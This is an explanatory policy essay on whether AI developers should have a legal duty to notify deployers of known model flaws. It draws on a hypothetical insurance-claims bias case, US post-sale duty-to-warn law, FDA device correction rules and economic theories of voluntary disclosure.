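# Should AI developers be required to tell deployers about known model flaws?

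## What a model flaw is and who could be told about it

Many companies build products on AI models that they did not train. The organisation that trains a model and offers it to others is its developer, and an organisation that uses the model in its own product, service or decisions is a deployer. Developers learn about faults from their own tests, before and after release, and from users and outside researchers. Deployers often cannot see those findings. Whether the law should require developers to share them is an open question in AI regulation, and similar questions arose earlier in product liability and computer security. The answer depends partly on what counts as a flaw, who would receive the warning and when, and how much a developer must know before a duty begins.

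### The supply chain

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an ordinary customer-service chatbot. One organisation supplies the language model, and another hosts it, which means running it and serving it to customers. An application builder adds safety filters and company-specific knowledge, and the customer's messages also shape the replies. Each party can generally see and control only the part it manages.

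In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. The result looks more like a network than a chain, because one firm can hold several positions at once. OpenAI, for instance, does research, provides models to others and runs its own chatbot. Still, most products have a path from a developer, often through a host, to a deployer and then to the people affected by the output.

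The developer knows the model best. It has the training data, the internal test results and the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). It can retrain the model or change the system around it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list the parts that may change after release, including the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message, the safety classifiers, and the routing that decides which model answers. They call such a change a silent update when it alters behaviour and the company does not disclose it.

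A developer may not see how customers use its model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from many developers on a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the company copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and outputs. A few models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are offered only on the condition that someone can review their use. Even for these models, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may review them, and does not share them with the developer. When a flaw appears only in real use on such a service, the developer will learn of it only if somebody reports it.

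The deployer, by contrast, sees its own prompts, the outputs and the complaints, and it can rewrite its instructions, change a threshold, add a human check or switch to another model. But it cannot probe an upstream model as it could one built in-house, as *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out. It may not know which version it is using, because some model names refer to one fixed version while others are aliases that the developer points at newer versions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that the name had referred to several versions. If a warning names only the affected version, a customer who knows only the alias cannot tell whether it applies to them.

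At the end of the path are the people about whom the system helps to decide. They usually see the decision and little else.

In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that developers and deployers should inform each other, because developers have privileged knowledge of the model and deployers control the context in which it is used. Developers should tell deployers the model's intended uses, and deployers should report its actual effects back to developers.

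### An insurance case

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 insurers use a developer's language model to sort claims. The model marks some claims as suspicious, and the insurers hold those back for checking. The developer then finds that the model wrongly marks 3% of claims written in non-native English, against 1% of other claims. An insurer that receives 10,000 claims of each kind in a month would wrongly hold back 300 claims in non-native English and 100 of the others, a difference of 200.

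The insurer could easily miss this. Its overall rate of wrongful flags is 400 in 20,000, or 2%, and that figure doesn't show any difference between language groups. To find the gap, staff would have to re-examine flagged claims by hand and then group them by the writer's language background, which an insurer may have no reason to record.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found the same kind of masking in real models. It measured how often AI evaluators, which are models that score text, gave the better of two answers a higher score. In a safety test, the evaluator Skywork-LLaMA-8B did so 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so it looked reliable in both. But with the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. The error favoured the language with less training data, which is a reason to test for the direction of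 such a flaw rather than guess it.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, is closer to the insurance case. It asked seven models which deposits in a set of records might be foreign, with either English or non-English names on the transfers. The models classed transfers as foreign in 15.7% of cases with English names, 74.0% with non-English names, and 92.4% with names in non-Latin scripts. The invented gap of two percentage points is modest by comparison.

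Writing style can have a similar effect. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) had six models judge emails by native and non-native writers. All six rated the non-native writers lower, as Japanese raters also did. Some of that gap may be fair, since learners tend to write less fluently. But the human raters also rated learners lower on social status and on solidarity, which is roughly the warmth a reader feels towards the writer. The models' ratings were largely similar, though with a smaller gap on solidarity.

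### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws and defines four terms that are easy to confuse. The examples on the right apply them to the insurance case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The model wrongly marks non-native writers' claims three times as often as others |
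| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a term from safety engineering | An insurer rejects every marked claim without a human check |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a term from software security | A particular phrase gets a fraudulent claim past the model |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A person with a valid claim goes unpaid |

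"Flaw" is the broadest of these words, covering faults that nobody has exploited and faults that have not yet hurt anyone. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have nearly identical definitions and differ mainly in which profession uses them. A clearer distinction is that a vulnerability is a flaw someone can exploit deliberately. By that definition, the language gap in the insurance case is a flaw but hardly a vulnerability.

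*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The developer sets out that intent and scope in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limitations. If the developer promises there that the model will treat all writers of English equally, the insurance gap is a flaw under both definitions. If the developer instead lists weaker performance on non-native English as a known limitation it does not plan to fix, the gap is not a flaw under the narrower definition. It can still be one under the broader definition, because it can breach an implied policy against unequal treatment.

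Under the narrower definition, a developer can tell in advance what it will have to answer for, and deployers can read about any limitation written into the card. But the developer, which has the most to lose from a finding, also decides what counts as a flaw. Cattell and colleagues foresee this problem and would widen a model's scope to include uses that become common, with an independent panel to settle disputes. The broad definition is a safer starting point for a legal duty, because legislators can add a threshold of seriousness but cannot easily recover flaws that a developer has defined away, though the broad definition still requires someone to interpret "implied policy."

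### Why model flaws are hard to pin down and repair

A conventional software bug is usually in the code, where a programmer can fix it. Models differ because their makers and users expect them to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A developer learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may require only fresh training data, but a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. They distinguish one-off errors, which fall within the model's normal error rate, from systematic errors, which stem from biases in the data. No single held-back claim reveals the insurance flaw, which appears only when two groups are compared. A badly chosen sample could hide the flaw or create the appearance of one.

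Repair is uncertain too. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its stated purpose. Cattell and colleagues expect that some flaws will prove impossible to fix, and that a flaw absent from one version may return in a later one. Often the realistic aim is mitigation, which reduces the harm without necessarily removing the flaw. *MortarBench* presents an agent that cut the average gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 percentage points, a large improvement that still leaves a large gap. A developer that waited for a complete fix before telling anyone might wait indefinitely.

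It can also be unclear whose flaw it is. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison to a blended soup, from which nobody can remove the ingredient that tastes wrong. An insurer's instructions and a host's settings may each be harmless alone but produce a bad result when both are combined with the model.

Finally, some flaws are transferable, meaning they appear in several models, often from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. The paper also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen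 model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference must come from models correctly agreeing that some applicants were weak, rather than from shared errors.

More recent work supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about how alike models are can change drastically with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions compared. If some wrong answers are more plausible than others, one third is too low a baseline for the multiple-choice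 result. Even so, an insurer that changes supplier cannot assume that the new model is free of the flaw. It also cannot assume that the new supplier knows about the flaw, because companies that receive flaw reports do not share them by default, according to Longpre and colleagues.

### Whom to tell, and when

A developer could disclose a flaw to a regulator, to its deployers or to the public. A regulator can investigate and compare companies, but a deployer runs the product and may be able to act within hours. For instance, a deployer that uses the model to screen claims could have a second person review flagged claims before it delays payment. Publishing the flaw informs claimants, journalists and researchers, but also anyone who wants to misuse the information.

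The EU AI Act already gives these audiences unequal access to information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to a hiring tool that a bank builds on another company's general-purpose model. Only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can get the fullest technical file. The bank gets only part of that information, mostly high-level descriptions of the model, its development and its data, although the bank is legally responsible for showing that the finished tool complies. The public gets a summary. The Act also uses "deployer" more narrowly than people usually do. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider", and the deployer is whoever operates the result, in this example the human resources department. An insurer that built and ran its own claims sorter would be both.

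All this is documentation, which describes a model as its developer understands it at the time of sale. A flaw discovered later calls for a flaw notice, because updating the documentation does not alert a customer who read it a year ago. A flaw notice is a message telling deployers which versions have the flaw, when it appears and what to do about it.

American product law distinguishes between these two moments. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered a golf car that its maker, Textron, had sold to a dealer in 2001. A decal on the dashboard warned against riding on the back, but a person standing there would not see it. In July 2003 a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a fall from the back of another Textron car wrote to the company and asked it to put a warning there. Three years later Roderick Jenks fell from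 the back of the car sold in 2001 and was seriously injured. The court allowed the claim that Textron had a continuing duty to warn, but did not decide whether the company had breached that duty.

The court defined that duty using the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. Under the Restatement, a seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its place would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or reasonably should know of a substantial risk, and whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of it. The seller must also be able to reach those people with a warning they can act on, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. A developer's two thousand business customers would seem easier to find than the riders of golf cars, but if they use the model through a host, the customer list may belong to the host.

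The dispute about AI flaws is mainly over whether developers should have to notify deployers after a sale. European law already requires documentation at the time of sale, and the debate there is about how much it should contain. Notice after a sale is more demanding for developers because they must admit a fault in something that customers have already bought and rely on.

### What it means for a developer to know

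A developer's knowledge of a flaw can range from suspicion to measurement. In the insurance case, it might first suspect a flaw when a claims handler complains or a tester notices odd results. It reproduces the flaw when it reruns the test on the same version, say by submitting identical claims in native and non-native wording, and sees the same pattern. It measures the flaw when it can put a rate on it, which takes a lot of data. With 100 claims of each kind, the expected result is three wrongful flags against one. That difference is about one standard error, the typical scatter due to chance, so chance could easily explain it. With 10,000 claims of each kind, the same two-point gap is about ten standard errors, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

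A flaw can reasonably be called known once there is credible evidence of it, whether from the developer's own tests, a user, a deployer or an outside researcher. Reproducing the flaw will normally be enough, and a careful outside report may be enough before the developer has reproduced it. Requiring developers to tell deployers at the first suspicion would cause too many false alarms, while waiting until the flaw was fully measured would let the 200 monthly errors continue in the meantime.

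Some laws go further and also cover what a company should have known. The US rules on reporting dangerous consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), treat a firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check the complaints it received. That wording was still in force in February 2026. Such a rule is meant for situations like that of the Textron letter, where the company's assistant general counsel asked the family's lawyer for more details but apparently told nobody else at the firm. Under the same standard, if fifty insurers had complained about claims in non-native English and the developer had never run the comparison, it could not defend its silence by saying it had no measurement.

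## The case that deployers and affected people have a right to know

Four arguments support the view that a developer with credible evidence of a flaw has a duty to warn its deployers. Each implies a slightly different version of that duty, and an objection that defeats one argument may not defeat the others.

### Four arguments for a right to know

The argument from control is that a deployer decides how much weight the model's output gets, so it can often prevent harm easily, but only if it knows what to guard against. An insurer that does not know about the language gap, for example, has no reason to add a second check on flagged claims. The developer already has that knowledge and can pass it on with little effort, and a company that can prevent serious harm to others with little sacrifice ought to do so. Insurers could test the model themselves, but then 2,000 of them would each pay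 for an audit to find something the developer already knows, and most would not think to compare these two groups of writers.

The argument from responsibility starts from the principle, found in law and ordinary morality, that the insurer is answerable for how it treats claims. It is unfair to blame a company for a danger it could not have discovered, but excusing the company leaves the claimant with nobody to hold to account. Requiring whoever knows about the danger to disclose it would resolve this problem. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of the US telecommunications agency's report on AI accountability, gives the example of an employer that uses AI in hiring and may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. Even an industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, called deployers the best judges of the risks of a specific use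 "when equipped with necessary information from developers", in a 2023 guide that NTIA quotes.

One objection is that the insurer chose the model and could have refused to buy without better information. During the drafting of the EU AI Act, some people similarly argued that rules for the companies at the end of the supply chain would be enough, because those companies would demand guarantees from their suppliers. *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, examined the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality or accuracy. Small deployers probably lacked the bargaining power to change those terms. A large insurer might have more success, so the argument from responsibility is strongest for small companies.

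The argument from consent centres on claimants, who did not choose the model and may not know that one is involved. Anyone who exposes people to a risk they never accepted should take reasonable care on their behalf. Claimants see only a late payment, so they cannot protect themselves, and the protection has to come through the insurer. An insurer can supervise its own claims handlers, and a customer whom one insurer treats badly can move to another, but moving may not help if 2,000 insurers use the same model. These differences help justify disclosing a model's flaws, even though a sceptic could object that human handlers make biased mistakes too and nobody has a right to a report on each one.

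The final argument is that silence can be dishonest, because a seller that knows of a danger and doesn't disclose it lets the buyer go on believing something false. This argument is most convincing when the developer has already said something on the subject. Suppose a developer promises in its model card that all writers of English will be treated equally, then measures the gap and leaves the card unchanged. It is then knowingly publishing a false statement. The accusation is harder to support if the card never mentioned language. Silence misleads buyers only if they take it to mean that there is nothing to report, and an influential economic theory holds that they take it as a sign of a problem.

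### The post-sale duty to warn

American product law already contains a duty close to the one these arguments support, the post-sale duty to warn in section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The court used this section in the golf car case. The Restatement is not binding by itself, and each state's courts decide whether to follow it. In *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania reproduced the section with its official comments, which explain the four conditions, all of which a claim must satisfy.

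The duty applies only if the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk. Under the comments, sellers need not monitor every product in the field, but a seller with reasonable grounds for suspicion may have to investigate, especially when the possible harm is great. No duty arises where accidents are both infrequent and minor. The language gap causes errors often enough to fall outside that exclusion. If all 2,000 insurers received 10,000 claims of each kind a month, the gap would account for 400,000 wrongly delayed claims every month.

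The seller must also be able to identify the people who need the warning and reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk. A developer can identify its direct customers from its account records, and the insurers can't see the gap in their own figures. In the golf car case, the maker argued that racetrack staff already knew that riding on the back was dangerous. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume, whatever the victim actually knew. A developer therefore could not excuse its silence by pointing to one insurer that had noticed the problem.

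The third condition is that a warning can reach these people and they can act on it. According to the comments, recipients need not be the original buyers if they can reduce the risk. An insurer that can add a human check qualifies. A claimant who received the same warning could do much less, perhaps only appeal sooner.

The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning. The comments describe that burden mainly as the expense of finding and communicating with people, which can be large for a product that has had several owners. The expense is small for a developer with 2,000 business accounts, though someone has to write an accurate notice and answer questions about it. The developer may fear losing customers far more than that expense, but the comments do not list lost business as part of the burden.

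The insurance case might still fail at the outset, because section 10 covers harm to persons or property, and a late payment is a loss of money. If the claim was for urgent medical treatment, the delay could injure someone, but a delayed claim for a stolen laptop would probably fall outside the section. A court would also have to accept that a model served over the internet is a product. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a pattern for a new law than as a ready-made remedy.

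Hosted models fit that pattern better than physical goods in some respects. A freezer maker may not know who owns one of its freezers 30 years later. In the Pennsylvania case, the plant that housed the freezer had changed owners, and a fire had destroyed most of the maker's customer records. A company that serves its own model knows which accounts are active and often which version they call, and it can contact them all in an afternoon. Unlike a freezer maker, it can also change the product for every customer at once.

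The fit is worse when a host holds the customer list, or when a developer publishes its weights for download and has no list at all. A warning that has to pass through another company may not reach the customer, as happened in *Walton v. Avco* (1992), which the Pennsylvania court summarised. Avco made a helicopter engine with a defective oil pump, discovered the defect after the sale and sent repair instructions to Hughes, which built the helicopter. Hughes did not pass them on to the owner or the service centres. A year later a service company overhauled the engine without repairing the pump, and the pilot and a passenger died in a crash. The state's supreme court held that Hughes had its own duty to warn. By the same reasoning, a host that receives a flaw notice should have to forward it.

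Courts disagree about how far the duty extends. In the Pennsylvania case, the Frick Company had sold the freezer in 1964. In the 1980s other makers began fitting a device that made burst valves less likely, but Frick did not tell existing owners about it. A valve burst in 1993, and the escaping ammonia killed a worker, Angela DeSantis. The court, with one judge dissenting, refused to adopt section 10 because Pennsylvania law required a defect at the time of sale and section 10 does not. But the New Hampshire court predicted that its state would accept the section, and cited decisions recognising some form of the duty in Maine, Massachusetts, Iowa, New York and Utah, among others.

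That disagreement matters less for models than it might seem. The language gap was in the model's weights at release, even if nobody measured it until later, so it resembles Avco's oil pump more than Frick's missing safety device. The harder cases are shortcomings that look like flaws only because a newer model does better. Developers release new versions often, and a duty to warn about every improvement would soon produce so many notices that nobody would read them. Henderson and Twerski, who worked on the Restatement, had this sort of burden in mind. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), they called post-sale warnings a "monster duty" and tried to define when it applies.

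Under the comments, a seller whose product was defective when sold generally remains liable for the harm even after making a reasonable effort to warn. This protects the injured person, but it also gives developers a reason to hesitate before putting a flaw in writing.

### Corrections and removals of medical devices

US rules on medical devices go further than section 10, because they require a report before anyone sues. Until 1990, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not require companies to report that they had recalled a device or helped customers correct one, according to *Corrections and Removals*, an article in MDDI, a trade magazine for device makers. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave it that power, and the FDA published the detailed rule in *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (1997).

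The rule applies when a manufacturer or importer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a breach of the law that may pose such a risk. RAPath's guide to the regulation, *21 CFR Part 806*, defines a removal as taking the device away from where it is used. A correction leaves the device there and includes repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling and inspection. A risk to health includes a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm. The company must send the FDA a written report within 10 working days of starting the correction or removal, according to eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, the official online text.

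The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (2024) does not require companies to report improvements in performance or quality that neither reduce a risk to health nor remedy a breach. Recalls are normally voluntary, but the FDA may order one if a company fails to recall a dangerous device, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains.

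The same design would work well for silent updates to models. Suppose the insurance developer quietly adjusts its model to close the language gap. That would be a correction, because the developer is modifying the product while customers continue to use it. If the law counted wrongful delay of claims as a relevant risk, the developer would have two weeks to report the change. It would not have to report an update that only made the model faster. But the distinction depends on the purpose of the change, so a developer that retrains a model for several reasons at once could dispute which one counts.

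The rule has two weaknesses as a precedent for telling deployers. The company reports to the FDA rather than to the hospital that uses the device, which is in the deployer's position. The reporting deadline also runs from when the company acts, so a company that knows of a danger and does nothing owes no report under this rule, although it may have duties under others. A law on AI flaws would do better to run the deadline from when the developer has credible evidence, as section 10 does.

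The device rule is stronger evidence that embarrassment is not a sufficient reason for silence. MDDI warned its readers that the public and competitors could obtain the reports and might use them to discredit a company or its products. Congress and the FDA required the reports anyway. Devices can kill people and most model flaws cannot, so the comparison supports mandatory notice for serious flaws more than for all flaws.

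### Whether markets force disclosure anyway

A law would be unnecessary if developers had to disclose their models' flaws to stay in business. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the best-known argument that sellers face this pressure. It describes a monopolist who sells boxes that may hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples afterwards, so the seller cannot lie, but it may say as little as it likes. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller leaves the box unlabelled, they conclude that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman whose customers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

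The argument also works with several sellers. Suppose that four developers have language gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and that each knows its own gap. If all of them stay silent, an insurer expects the average, 1.5. The developer with no gap therefore gains by publishing its result. The average among the other three is then 2, so the developer with a one-point gap publishes too. That raises the average to 2.5, so the developer with a two-point gap also publishes. Only the developer with a three-point gap is still silent, and the insurer can infer its gap from that. Economists call this process unravelling.

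If it worked perfectly, it would also defeat the argument from honesty, since silence could not deceive buyers who always interpret it correctly. But the result depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, which the table compares with the market for AI models.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI models |
|---|---|
| Quality runs along a single, well-defined scale | Poorly. A model can be excellent at summarising claims and unfair to some of the people who write them |
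| Sellers know their own quality and buyers do not | In part. Developers know their test results but see little of how customers use the model |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Poorly. A message is cheap, but checking a flaw, explaining it and facing possible claims are not |
| The seller is a monopolist, or competitors do not react to each other | Poorly. A few leading developers watch one another closely |
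| Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality | Doubtful when the improvement mainly benefits people other than the buyer |
| Buyers are all alike | Poorly. A bank, a hospital and a games company worry about different flaws |
| Buyers correctly judge the quality of sellers who stay silent | Doubtful, on the experimental evidence |
| Buyers know the range of quality on offer | Poorly. Public benchmarks rarely cover flaws in one particular use |

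The assumption that sellers know their own quality matters. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a result by the economist Dye (1985) that sellers with bad news can hide among sellers who do not know their own quality. Suppose there are eight developers, two with each of the gaps above, and only one in each pair has measured its gap. The developers that have measured gaps of 0 and 1 publish. The six that stay silent are the four that have never run the test and the two that know their gaps are 2 and 3. The average gap in this group is about 1.8 points. Neither developer with a known gap has a reason to publish, because insurers already assume a smaller one. This is probably the most realistic version for AI, since outsiders cannot easily tell which tests a developer has run.

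The pressure to disclose is also weaker when most large models share a flaw. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. News of the danger would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer that publishes a shared flaw faces the same problem, because buyers may use AI less instead of switching to the developer whose model is least affected.

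The theory is also about sales, whereas a flaw notice comes after the sale. A buyer comparing offers may notice that one seller has left out a figure. An insurer that hears nothing from its developer for a month learns very little, because it would usually hear nothing whether or not the developer had found a flaw. If deployers pay by use and can leave at any time, the developer still has future sales to protect, but those deployers need some reason to ask about flaws.

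Grossman accepted in a footnote that a disclosure law appears to have benefits when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects in a house. An insurer is in a similar position. It could ask about the treatment of non-native English if it suspected a gap, but it cannot ask about every possible difference between every pair of groups. But Grossman thought that broad disclosure laws could backfire, since a seller that fears lawsuits will overwhelm its buyers with irrelevant facts. That is a good reason to restrict flaw notices to known and serious flaws. He also advised readers to treat his conclusion against such laws "with extreme caution" when disclosure is costly.

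Grossman also showed that warranties could replace disclosure. If a seller can't describe quality convincingly, it can promise to pay when the product fails, and buyers will then distrust any seller that offers less than full cover. The "as is" terms of 2023 fall far short of the full cover this predicts. One likely reason is that Grossman assumed buyers don't affect the chance of failure. An insurer's own instructions can make a model perform much worse, so a developer offering full cover would also pay for its customers' mistakes.

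Even perfectly sceptical buyers would push sellers to reveal only what the buyers care about. Here the buyer is the insurer, while the claimant bears most of the loss. An insurer that wrongly delays payments may even earn a little interest on the money. Unravelling therefore does not answer the argument from consent.

None of this proves that a legal duty would do more good than harm. Dranove and Jin cite a finding by Jovanovic (1982) that if sellers stay silent only because disclosure is costly, requiring it wastes resources. Silence may be better when a flaw is minor and would take weeks to document.

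### An experiment on silence

Laboratory experiments can test how sceptical people are. In Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, participants played a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender revealed. The experimenters also asked both sides to state their beliefs, so they could distinguish players who misread silence from those who read it correctly but chose badly.

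Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. But receivers' actions and stated beliefs both suggested that many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

Suppose, for example, that quality runs from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and that senders withhold grades 1 and 2. The average grade of silent senders is then 1.5. If receivers guess 2.5, a sender with a grade of 2 gains half a point by staying silent, and a sender with a grade of 1 gains one and a half. A sender with a grade of 3 still discloses. Silence benefits the worst senders as long as receivers overestimate the grades of those who stay silent, and the experiment suggests that senders can tell when receivers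 do.

A purchasing department may be harder to fool than the players in a laboratory game, since it has staff, contracts and more money at stake. But receivers in the game have the advantage of knowing that the sender has something to reveal, while an insurer does not know whether there is anything to ask about. Buyers outside the laboratory also get little feedback. They could learn to distrust silence if they regularly found out afterwards what sellers had hidden, but an insurer that never discovers the language gap cannot learn from it. The result therefore supports the argument from honesty, because silence does seem to give many buyers a false impression.

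### Who holds the right, and what satisfies it

The arguments differ on who is wronged when a developer doesn't disclose a known flaw. Under the arguments from control and consent, the silence wrongs the claimant, and the developer should notify the insurer because the insurer can act. Under the arguments from responsibility and honesty, the silence wrongs the insurer itself.

If the right belongs only to insurers, an "as is" clause might end it, because a company can sign away a protection that exists for its own benefit. An insurer has no authority to give up a protection that exists for claimants, so a law should treat affected people as the ones it protects, even if the notice goes to the deployer. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, took a compatible position in comments that NTIA quotes, arguing that any duty to inform people about how an AI tool operates should rest with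 the deployer that exposes them to it.

If the developer tells only the insurer, the insurer may do nothing. For claimants to have a right of their own, the insurer would also need a duty either to reduce the risk or to tell the people affected. The developer would find it hard to tell them itself because it usually doesn't know who they are.

Repairing a flaw quickly does not fully satisfy the right either. If the developer closes the language gap after three months, each insurer will already have wrongly delayed about 600 claims because of it, and the repair does not help those claimants. The insurer needs to know the dates and versions involved so that it can reopen the files, and it may need to check that its own instructions still work with the changed model. The device rule similarly requires a company to report a correction it is already making. If the developer repairs a flaw before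 any customer has used the affected version, no notice is needed because there is nobody to warn.

Flaws that nobody can mitigate are a harder case. Section 10 would not require a warning about them, because its third condition is that people can act on the warning. The argument from control gives the same answer, but the argument from honesty still supports a warning, since a buyer can be misled about a danger it cannot reduce. Such flaws are probably rare, however, because a deployer can usually stop using the model for the affected task. Even if the flaw is transferable, an insurer can go back to sorting claims by hand, but it can consider that option only if it knows about the flaw.

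## The case for leaving disclosure to the developer

People who oppose a legal duty to disclose can still want developers to warn their customers. They argue that the developer is the best judge of which findings deserve a warning, and that a law would replace its judgment with paperwork. They also worry about reputation, trade secrets, cost and free speech.

### The argument for discretion

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has published one version of this position, Perault's *AI Model Facts*. Perault calls transparency a worthwhile goal and suggests that the law could require a short sheet of plain facts about each model and leave any further disclosure voluntary.

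A developer runs far more tests than it could usefully report, so someone has to choose which results to disclose. The developer's staff are well placed to choose because they built the tests and can often tell whether an alarming result comes from a fault in the model or in the test. Legislators would have to decide in advance which findings matter for models that do not exist yet.

Many alarming results are also false. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 pairs of groups, such as native and non-native writers, and flags any gap that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. If the model has a real flaw on 20 of the pairs and the test catches 80% of them, it finds 16 real flaws. It also raises about 49 false alarms among the other 980 pairs, so about three in four of its findings are wrong. If the developer reported one of these false alarms to 2,000 insurers and each spent ten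 hours on it, they would waste 20,000 hours and probably read the next notice less carefully.

A legal duty could make the notices worse. Perault points out that disclosure laws penalise companies for inaccurate or incomplete statements, so companies spend heavily on avoiding errors. The safest course is to report everything in vague terms. Some proposals that Perault mentions would require labels warning that AI content may be "inaccurate", which is true of every model's output. An insurer told that "accuracy may vary between groups of users" would not know which claims to check.

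Companies also disclose a good deal without being legally required to. Perault's examples are system cards, which describe a model and how its developer trained it, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety practices. Other developers might copy these documents or try to improve on them, much as search and social media companies came to publish reports on how they moderate content.

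The noise is the easiest of these problems to reduce. If the developer in the example repeats its test on fresh data, with the same error rates, it will keep about 13 of the 16 real flaws and only two or three of the 49 false alarms. A duty to disclose that normally begins once the developer has reproduced a flaw would spare deployers most false warnings, and a threshold of seriousness would remove many trivial ones.

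How much a finding matters depends on how the model is used, so the claim that the developer knows best is only half right. The language gap hardly matters to a games company that uses the same model to write dialogue, and a developer that cannot see its customers' prompts is badly placed to decide what matters to them. The developer's judgment is also least reliable when a finding would reduce its sales, because the developer then has a reason to decide that the finding doesn't matter.

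A law can make it hard for developers to be vague by specifying what a notice must contain, such as the measured error rate. The voluntary documents that Perault praises describe a model or a company's general practices, and none of them is a flaw notice.

### Reputation and the first developer to disclose

A developer that warns 2,000 customers should expect the news to reach its competitors and the press. Investors seem to punish this sort of news about conventional software. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) examined software companies' share prices around when vulnerabilities in their products became public. Prices fell on average, and they fell further when the flaw was severe or the company had no patch ready.

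The result about patches is especially relevant to AI because a software company can limit the damage by preparing a repair before the announcement, while a model developer may have no complete repair to offer for months, if ever. But the study covered public announcements of security holes, and a notice to insurers about an error rate would probably attract less attention. A fall in the share price is also not a loss to society if it only corrects investors' inflated opinion of the product.

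The worry about reputation is most convincing when companies disclose at different times. Suppose three developers each know of four serious flaws in their models. One tells its customers about all four, and the others say nothing. A buyer who counts disclosed flaws ranks the most open company last, although the models are equally good. A more sceptical buyer would assume that the silent companies had flaws too, but in the laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin many people were not sceptical enough. Each developer therefore prefers to let another disclose first.

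A rule that binds all three companies removes this penalty, because the buyer then sees four flaws at each and has no reason to avoid any one company. A developer that wants to disclose but fears being the only one to do so could reasonably support such a law. The three could instead agree among themselves to disclose, but each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, and the others would struggle to detect it.

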